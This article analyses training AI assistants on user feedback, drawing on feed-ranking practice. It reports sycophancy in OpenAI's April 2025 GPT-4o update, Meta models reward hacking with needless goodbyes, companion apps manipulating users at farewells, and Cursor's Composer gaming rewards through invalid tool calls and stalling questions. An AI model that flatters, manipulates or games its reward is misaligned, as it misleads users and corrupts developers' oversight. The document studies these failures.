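# Applying recommender-system remedies to AI assistants trained on user feedback

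## How feeds and assistants learn from their users

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as social network posts, videos, songs or products. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Meta AI, uses a large language model to write replies to whatever a person types. Companies improve both by recording what users do and adjusting the software to get more of the behaviour they want, including engagement and retention. Engagement is what a user does with an item or reply, like clicking, reacting, watching or continuing the chat. Retention is whether the user comes back to the product after a given time.

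### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case, because the company has published much of its code. In the 2023 version, opening the "For You" feed set off a search that gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A small model thinned these out. A larger neural network then estimated, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular user would reply to it, repost it, like it and so on. The last step multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the products:

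S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p is the predicted probability of one kind of action, and w is that action's weight. Posts with a higher S rank higher. Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt this ranker for a simulation in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* They give its main 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

The network learns to estimate the probabilities from records of what users did with earlier posts, and what they do with today's feed becomes new training data. People set the weights, deciding how much a reply counts relative to a like. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the released code did not include the weights. Twitter adjusted them too often to keep them there, and had to publish them separately.

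In an invented example of what a weight can do, post A is a question about a local school and post B is a joke.

| | Chance of reply | Chance of repost | Chance of like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 4% | 1% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Post B | 2% | 5% | 40% | 0.52 | 0.35 |

With the 2023 weights, post A scores 13.5 × 0.04 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.60 and beats the joke. If the reply weight drops to 5 and the other two weights stay the same, the joke wins, even though the posts and the user haven't changed. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 9.5.

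X cut its reply weight from 13.5 to 5 in the weights it published in August 2026. When Li and Gao put the new weights into their simulation, the overall order of posts barely changed (it had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old order). A new weight can reverse the order of particular pairs of posts while leaving most of the feed much as it was.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, which readers of the code often miss. The August weights included −234 for reporting a post, and a rumour spread that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walk through the repository, explains that this is wrong because reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, and only a very large weight lets it affect the score noticeably. A 0.1% chance of a report lowers the score by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it.

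The same sum can include quantities such as watch time, with a weight on each predicted second. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximizing clicks to maximizing a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the record of a workshop that brought together staff from seven large platforms and academic researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also report that most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, though the full formula often has hundreds of other terms. Platforms have a commercial reason to rank this way, since it keeps users on the platform longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over the next three months.

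### Four levels at which a metric can be an objective

People often say that a platform "maximizes engagement". Cunningham and colleagues point out that the phrase can mean four things, depending on where in the company the metric is used.

| Level | What it governs | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What the whole firm or a team aims for | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
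| Holdout goal | What a team has achieved over 6 to 12 months, against a group of users who did not get its new features | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
| Launch test | Whether one new feature ships, after an experiment of a week or two | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking formula | Which post comes first for this user now | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

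The launch test is an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product.

Suppose the managers of a video service want people to come back, so they make daily active users the company goal. The recommendations team promises to raise that number relative to a holdout group by the end of the year. An engineer on the team tests an idea for ten days, which is usually too short to show much about who comes back, so the team judges the idea by clicks and views. The formula that ranks the videos uses only predicted clicks. Each level relies on a measure that is quicker to obtain than the one above it, on the assumption that the two rise and fall together.

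There is little evidence to support that trust. Platforms want to know which weights in the formula maximize long-term retention, but the workshop found no agreed way to determine them. Experiments would have to be large, long and very numerous. Past data are plentiful, but they mix the effect of a post with differences between the people who saw it. Engineers therefore rely on rules of thumb, such as that actions requiring effort, like writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, are better signs of retention than easy ones.

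The levels also matter to anyone reforming a feed. If a company removes clicks from its ranking formula but keeps using them in launch tests, it will still approve changes that raise clicks.

### How an assistant learns

Developers start an assistant from a model that has learned to continue text by training on a vast body of writing. They then train it further. OpenAI describes the order of this training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it wrote after withdrawing an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model that had flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, the developers' software scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The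 model's policy is its rule for choosing replies, expressed as probabilities.

No company can pay people to read every reply during training, so developers usually get the score from a reward model. This is a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and predicts, as a single number, how a rater would judge the reply. In the classic training method, paid raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers adjust the network until its scores fit those choices.

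The link between numbers and picks is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the reward model gives reply A the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B), then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every reply changes nothing. In training, each real pick produces a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model had given it. If the rater did choose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is 1.31, and the network moves the two scores closer together. After many thousands of comparisons it can score replies that no rater has seen.

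*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta ran the whole procedure on a version of its Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the policy wrote four replies, a reward model scored them, and the best one was used in the next update. Meta repeated this for about 10,000 steps, with a penalty on KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) to keep the policy close to the original model. The three reward models covered helpfulness, safety and users' heart reactions. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in different runs.

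Those weights resemble a feed's weights, since they set how much of one good the developer will give up for another. But a feed applies its weights each time someone opens the app, so an engineer can change them in an afternoon. An assistant's weights change the policy during training, so to undo their effect the developer must train again or go back to an older model. Training also changes what the assistant writes, while a feed can only reorder posts that people have already written.

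### Raters and users

Meta trained its helpfulness and safety models on annotator preferences, which are paid raters' judgments about which of two replies is better. It trained its heart model on a user signal, meaning a reaction or behaviour recorded from ordinary users. Han and colleagues favour the user signal because, they argue, annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not care about the same things as the public.

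Rater comparisons and user feedback have different faults. Raters must choose between two replies shown side by side, while users see one reply and usually don't react to it. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. The hearts were concentrated in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them as a warm way to end a conversation. Because this data had no pairs to compare, Meta trained the heart model as a classifier that estimates the chance of a reply receiving a heart. It used a million training examples, in which it had raised the share of hearts to 10%.

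Assistants can learn from users' messages as well as from button clicks. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses what people type next as the training signal. In its example, a user who wanted only a yes or no gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. The method then compares how probable the model finds each word of its reply with and without the complaint in view. If the complaint lowers a word's probability, training makes that word less likely in future. AI models can also judge replies. xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, uses other AI models as reward models for qualities that no simple check can verify.

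### Training on a signal and choosing by it

A developer can use thumbs-up data in two ways. It can include the data in the reward, so that every training update pushes the model towards replies that receive a thumbs-up. Or it can leave the data out of training, build several candidate models, and launch the one that gets the most thumbs-ups. For its April 2025 update, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data both as an additional reward in training and among the measures in the A/B test before launch.

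Meta found that it could use its heart model to choose among candidate versions of its assistant before any user saw them. Han and colleagues ran ten earlier versions, none trained directly on hearts, through a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and averaged the predicted scores for each version. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions recorded in live tests. They conclude that Meta could block any release that would lower the rate of heart reactions, provided it also checked helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

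Using user feedback to choose among a handful of finished models influences an assistant less than training on that feedback, which shapes thousands of updates. But a slight preference in each choice can still change a model noticeably over time. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

Retention is more likely to influence an assistant through the choice of which model to release than through the reward. Han and colleagues warn that reward models have difficulty predicting very long-term signals such as retention, and feed engineers have much the same trouble with their weights. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and cares less about time spent or clicks. It describes this as a company goal but does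 not say whether retention is used in training or in choosing between models. A developer could truthfully say that it does not train on retention while still using retention to decide which model its users get.

### Why a proxy parts from what it stands for

Clicks, hearts and return visits are proxies that a company measures in place of something it cannot measure, such as whether the product did the user any good. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) cites clickbait as proof that a click can mislead. Mark Zuckerberg conceded in 2018 that people engage more with posts as they approach the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content" (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users rated a smaller share of the posts with the very highest reach as good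 for the world, and a larger share as bad for it, than they did for posts in general.

The pattern has exceptions. In the 2020 experiment, switching users to chronological feeds raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the ordinary feeds already ranked posts using measures of quality as well as predicted engagement, so the result does not show that engagement alone is a safe basis for ranking.

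A proxy can track its target closely until somebody starts to optimize it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose that each step up in usefulness raises a reply's chance of a thumbs-up by 4 percentage points, and each step up in flattery raises it by 6. As long as the assistant flatters everybody about equally, the differences between its replies come almost entirely from usefulness, and an analyst will find that thumbs-ups track usefulness closely. If the assistant is then rewarded for thumbs-ups, training will move it toward flattery, because flattery raises the chance more per step and agreeing with people is often easier than being right. The analyst's correlation was real, but it described replies from before anyone trained on thumbs-ups.

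Meta's case for hearts rests partly on the finding that users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. People who already like a product may both send more hearts and return more often, so this correlation cannot show that an assistant trained to earn hearts would keep its users, let alone serve them better. The heart model also sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores, because people seldom send a heart to an assistant that has just turned them down.

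### Four remedies from the feeds

Critics of feeds, and some of the engineers who run them, have proposed four main remedies. A long-term holdout keeps a randomly chosen group of users off a change for months or years, so that comparing them with everyone else can reveal effects too slow for a launch test. Stated-preference labels record users' answers to direct questions, such as whether a post was worth their time. The platform trains a model to predict those answers and includes the prediction in its ranking formula. Limits on optimization keep a system from maximizing its score beyond the range in which the score is meaningful. Outside audits let people who do not work for the company examine its system's behavior or code, though the available code may be incomplete. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 code back from the finished feed and found 13 places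 where it depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released.

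## What happened when assistants were trained on users' reactions

Several companies have described using people's reactions to shape a chatbot. An early case came from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message and a small reward model, trained on users' behaviour, picked the one to send. The researchers did not change the chatbot itself.

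The reward model's training labels came from what users did after each old reply, so no paid raters were needed. One version predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and a third predicted both together. Separate groups of new users each used a chatbot with one of these versions for thirty days, while a comparison group used a chatbot with no reward model.

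| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of the comparison group still used the app on day 30, a 30.3% improvement would raise that to about 13%. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so the two measures were not interchangeable, even in an app built for chatting. The retention gains kept growing through the month. Irvine and colleagues treat engagement as the proper goal of a social chatbot, and they did not study whether the people who stayed benefited from doing so.

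### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI used users' reactions to train the model itself. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to the assistant's memory and fresher training data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests.

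A weighted sum shows how this can happen without anyone removing the old signal. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1 point more than a flattering one, while users' thumbs give the flattering reply 2 points more. If the main reward has 90% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.9 to 0.2. If its share drops to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.8 to 0.6. (These numbers are invented.)

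The fullest outside account of the launch is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the investigation, engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes, then A/B tested the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety with some users. Users preferred the replies of one version, known inside the company as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

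OpenAI says it compares "usage patterns", among other things, in such a test, but doesn't specify which patterns. If the four employees are right, retention helped decide which model hundreds of millions of people received, whether or not it was part of the training reward.

Before launch, OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated language. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

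Both accounts agree that OpenAI gave its metrics more weight than the impressions of some staff when it decided to launch the model. Its tests showed good results, and users in the A/B test liked the model. The staff's impressions were the only evidence against launching. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

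A model that had done well in an A/B test therefore lasted about four days in public. The two outcomes need not conflict, because the test counted how many people liked the replies they got, while the complaints came from the company's most vocal users. Most people may have liked HH until OpenAI withdrew it. The rollback shows that OpenAI came to regard users' preferences as a poor guide, not that the test measured those preferences wrongly.

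It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift and that each of the changes may have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal finding that the company had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to retrain HH without the new reward and compare the two versions. Neither account describes such a comparison.

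The restored version, GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The reward that OpenAI added for HH cannot explain the flattery in GG, which came before HH.

However, users' preferences had been shaping GPT-4o for longer than that. OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* (The Wall Street Journal, December 2025) reported that OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal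 tests of science and reasoning, according to people involved in the training. But those versions did well with users, so engineers kept using these signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overuse could make the model unsafe.

If that report is accurate, much of GPT-4o's popularity came from its manner. A pleasant manner has some value, since people may ask an assistant more questions if they enjoy using it. But OpenAI could not tell from a rise in user preference whether the assistant's answers had become more correct.

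The reported harms are serious but hard to connect to any one update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, but the reporters describe damaging conversations throughout the spring and summer, when people were using other versions. The cases also don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It drew that sample after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no matching figure for the April models. Such a figure would still not show how many distressed users the assistant had made worse.

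OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block launches over personality or honesty problems, even when A/B results were good. Its first statement also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But OpenAI still had commercial reasons to watch usage. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer new version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in December.

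Some users had grown very attached to the old model, GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some began building their own versions when they faced losing it in February 2026. They might have done so because the model had helped them or because they had become dependent on it, and in both cases they would appear in OpenAI's data as loyal users.

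### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

Meta ran a controlled comparison, which the GPT-4o case lacks. Han and colleagues randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of their three Llama versions, which differed only in the weight given to heart reactions. Each version received at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
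| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain in hearts is secure. Han and colleagues put it between about 19% and 37%, and the smaller gain between about 1% and 19%. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because they calculated them as though every prompt were an independent trial. In fact they assigned users rather than individual prompts, and one enthusiastic user can send many hearts. A corrected range for the smaller gain might include zero.

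Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because only differences between scores matter. With a weight of 0.3, the average score fell by 0.25. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size means the reply from the version without the heart reward would be preferred about 56% of the time. The drop of 0.07 at the lower weight corresponds to about 52%. A single user would have trouble noticing either difference, but a company serving millions of people should care about both.

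It is also unclear why helpfulness fell. Raising the heart weight reduced helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 64% and then to 54%. People may send hearts to less helpful replies, or the model may just have received less training in being helpful. The second explanation has some support, since Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together. Hearts and safety moved in opposite directions. Violations rose by 1.4 percentage points at the lower heart weight, then stayed level when the weight tripled.

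The replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so Meta considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

Training also led to clear reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Hearts often marked the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The trained models began to say goodbye more often. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the higher heart weight wished them well and said "Bye!" turn after turn. In another example, the version with the lower weight answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to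 chat. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one trained without hearts.

The goodbyes account for little of the 28% gain because they appeared in only about 2 more replies out of every 100. If each of those replies drew hearts at twice the usual rate, the overall heart rate would rise by about 2%. Most of the other 26 points must have come from changes that are harder to spot, such as the warmer tone. A filter that removed every needless "bye" would leave most of the effect in place.

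Han and colleagues found the hack mainly by reading replies. They conclude that such "friendliness hacks" limit how heavily Meta can weight hearts, and that trying several weights is an effective way to find the limit. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score. A needless goodbye would then earn no reward. In a weighted sum, a large enough heart score can make up for a poor answer.

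Thumbs-ups were less strongly associated with retention than hearts were. Users whose share of thumbs-ups was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 5% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-downs was associated with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent and how often they generated images on the first day, which removes some of the difference between keen and casual users, but hardly all of it.

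Even if hearts did cause people to return, the effect of this training would be tiny. The highest weight raised the share of replies that received a heart by only 0.028 percentage points. The retention analysis found 8% higher odds of returning for every 10 points, so if it used the same measure, those odds would rise by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report no retention figures from the live test, and a model that keeps ending conversations might well have lowered retention.

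The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on a reaction produces more of that reaction, but much weaker evidence about whether users benefited. Someone who asks for relationship advice and sends a heart liked the reply at that moment, though the advice may still have been bad.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

A second Meta team said its goal was engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed between August 2024 and April 2025.

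The team could not train directly on how much people used the product, because no formula relates a small change in one reply to a user's activity that week, so it used proxies. The main reward model was trained on the choices of paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Smaller models predicted user signals, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. After each launch, the team collected new conversations, updated the reward models, trained the next version and compared it with the current one in a seven-day A/B test. Annotators and launch tests can both select for engagement, so an assistant can become more engaging even if user signals play little part in its training.

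The tests had two main measures, breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of the test's periods in which a user engages at all, averaged across users. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three of seven days scores 3/7. Depth is total engagement divided by the number of people who engaged at least once. Nie and colleagues do not say what they count as engagement.

Depth can be misleading by itself. If eight users send 5 messages each and two send 50 each, the average is 14. If four of the light users then leave, the average rises to 20, although nobody has sent an extra message. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

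Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the model they replaced, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Some of the improvement came from images rather than the wording of replies. Letting users ask for images added 1.7% to breadth, and letting the model send images unprompted accounted for part of a further 2.1%.

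Several measures of quality also improved. Wrongful refusals in ordinary users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the characters followed their creators' instructions more reliably. But mathematical and programming ability declined. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics and 66.6% on a set of programming problems, while the general Llama model of the same size scored 68.0% and 86.0%. This decline may be an ordinary result of specializing a model for chat, and people who talk to fictional characters may not mind it.

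Version 12 was the failure, with breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth down 2.9% in the live test. Before a launch, the team calculates a win rate, which is how often the reward model scores the new version's reply above the old version's reply to the same prompt. Successful versions had usually won between 50% and 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on conversations from ordinary users but only 43.7% on conversations from inside the company.

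Nie and colleagues diagnose over-optimization, which means pushing a score so high that what it was meant to measure gets worse. Training had moved the model towards kinds of replies for which the reward model had little evidence, so the reward model's high scores for them were unreliable. The team now keeps win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%, and treats a large gap between the two sets of conversations as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed these rules, and engagement rose again.

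The evidence for that particular ceiling is weak, since it comes from one failure and a few successes. The team also reduced emoji use after version 12, so the ceiling was not the only change. Emojis alone don't explain the failure well, because version 11 also used many of them and had one of the largest gains in depth. The ceiling is meant only to keep the reward model useful for predicting engagement, so a version that raised engagement at users' expense would still pass.

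The team also tried the user-signal models as rewards and judged them unfit for direct use in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues give four reasons:

- People often skip the thumbs-up when an assistant asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. A model trained on their thumbs therefore favours long answers over useful questions.
- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The model learns to value those.
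- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies by activity, with romantic role-play differing from image requests, for example. A reward model can score well by recognizing the activity, without judging the reply.
- A user who was already happy tends to react well to whatever comes next, so the reward model gives the latest reply credit for earlier ones.

The second reason matches the goodbyes in the heart experiment, and the first may help explain why the models trained on hearts asked fewer questions. But the two Meta teams drew different conclusions. Han and colleagues found that a small weight on hearts gave a reasonable balance, while Nie and colleagues kept user signals out of reinforcement learning. They used predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversations only to help rank candidate replies, then trained the model to imitate the best ones. Products that serve different purposes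 may need different policies. Nie and colleagues call their study of these signals small and do not report how large each bias was, so their list of known hazards does not prove that the signals are useless.

Correcting a reward model's biases will not always correct the assistant's, as the team's experiment with emojis shows. They hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not score replies higher for containing them, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. Language models often copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation, and training strengthened this tendency.

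This is the most sustained record of an assistant becoming more engaging, covering fifteen versions, but it includes no measure of how users fared. Nie and colleagues mention well-being as one of the characters' purposes, but their live results concern use. A 19.4% rise in engagement depth could mean that people enjoyed better conversations or that they found it harder to stop, and a seven-day count of engagement can't distinguish between the two.

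### A coding agent that learns from its users every few hours

The makers of Cursor, a programming tool, have since disclosed a much faster cycle for Composer, a model that edits users' code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests. It can release a new version as often as every five hours.

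In an A/B test of this training, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may have contributed to the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. When Irvine and colleagues added one second of delay to Chai's chatbot, conversations became 3% shorter.

Whether a programmer keeps an edit reflects real outcomes more closely than a heart reaction does, since bad code tends to cause trouble for the person who keeps it. Composer still found ways to exploit the reward. It reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. The company had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so they earned neither reward nor penalty. For example, if success earned +1 and failure −1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success would earn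 an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while an invalid call would earn 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until the company began to count them as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward. Meta's heart reward had halved the number of questions, while Cursor's reward produced too many, and neither reward measured whether a question was needed.

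Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done are unforgiving and each hack in effect becomes a bug report. That is plausible for code, where a programmer can see that the file has not changed. Real users are a weaker safeguard against sycophancy, since a user who enjoys the flattery has no reason to report it.

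## Three views of whether the remedies carry over

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor each found that a model had learned something they had not meant to teach it. There are three common explanations. The first is that companies judge success too soon, in which case they can run longer experiments. The second is that they give users' reactions too much weight and too little scrutiny, in which case they can reduce that weight. The third is that users' approval is the wrong target, however long a company waits to measure it, in which case neither change will help much.

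### Reward long-term value

People who work on feeds developed the long-term argument. A feature that pesters or manipulates people can raise engagement during a launch test, while the harm, such as lost trust, takes months to appear. A company that measured and rewarded long-term results would take that harm into account and stop shipping such features. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* gives the example of a change that cuts annoying notifications. Daily use may dip at first, and the team may drop the change, even though over several months it would have made people more satisfied and more likely to stay. According to Stray and Hadfield, many critics of feeds, and some people who work on them, want platforms to optimize for "some measure of long-term value for users".

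Pinterest has put a version of this into practice. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards based on what follows a recommendation, such as a deeper session, a pattern of negative reactions, or a new use of Pinterest outside the person's established interests. In A/B tests, these rewards consistently improved engagement and retention metrics. The long-term approach is therefore practical for a feed, but those metrics don't measure whether people were better off.

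The reformers made this case about ranking, and they may not all extend it to chatbots. Cunningham turned to assistants in *A Model of Chatbots* (2025), but that paper is about the accuracy of their answers, which it models as depending on how far a question is from those seen in training.

OpenAI applied the long-term diagnosis to ChatGPT. In its first statement on the April 2025 update, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In August 2025, it added that it was improving how it measured long-term, real-world usefulness.

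Some evidence from companion chatbots fits this diagnosis. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports on research that found five of six companies' apps used manipulative replies when a user said goodbye, such as ignoring the farewell or implying that the user needed the chatbot's permission to leave. All six kinds of manipulation studied kept people chatting longer than the control conditions did. But participants also reported anger and guilt, and the researcher Julian De Freitas warned that some of the tactics could drive users away in the long run. If so, a company that measured retention over several months would reject a tactic that looked good in a week's message counts. A warning is weaker evidence than a measured loss of users, however, and the company would still keep any tactic that held people without annoying them.

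The long-term view also requires something to measure. OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Suppose 60 of every 100 people who try assistant A still use it after six months, all because it helps them. Of every 100 who try assistant B, 45 stay because it helps and another 20 stay because they depend on it and find it hard to stop. A company choosing by six-month retention would pick B (65%) over A (60%). Measuring retention after a year instead would change the result only if the dependence wore off.

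Retention can also understate how much an assistant helped. Somebody who used one to find a job may have no reason to return, and OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute urges platforms to question whether engagement of any duration is a good proxy for value to users. The strongest form of the long-term view is therefore that companies should find a better measure as well as wait longer.

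### Keep user signals secondary

Developers who train on user reactions usually defend them as one signal among several. They argue that every available measure has faults, including the judgments of paid raters, and that users know things raters don't, such as whether a reply solved their problem. In their view, a faulty signal can still improve a model if other rewards penalize its faults and staff catch the rest. They conclude that developers should keep user signals, give them a low weight and watch the results.

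OpenAI took this position even when explaining what had gone wrong, writing that the thumbs signal "is often useful; a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Han and colleagues trust users' reactions more than raters' guidelines, but even they do not claim to optimize users' true satisfaction.

Meta's team tried to correct the heart model's bias against proper refusals by using a small safety classifier to filter misleading examples out of the model's training data. This helped only marginally, and the team instead left the examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. That worked only partly, since safety violations still rose.

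A low weight on hearts can limit the damage. Suppose a developer scores each reply as 0.7 times its helpfulness plus 0.1 times its chance of a heart. Two replies' chances of a heart can differ by at most 1, so hearts can outweigh a helpfulness gap of at most 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.14 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer the more helpful of two replies that far apart only 54% of the time, so little is lost. With a heart weight of 0.3, hearts can outweigh a gap of up to 0.43 points, at which raters would prefer the more helpful reply 61% of the time.

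Meta's training did not have this protection. Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts, so the heart model alone scored replies to prompts in the heart set. A needless goodbye there lost no points for being unhelpful. The penalty for drifting from the original model still applied, and training on the other prompts pulled the model back towards helpfulness, but neither limited how much helpfulness the model could give up in a single reply for a higher heart score.

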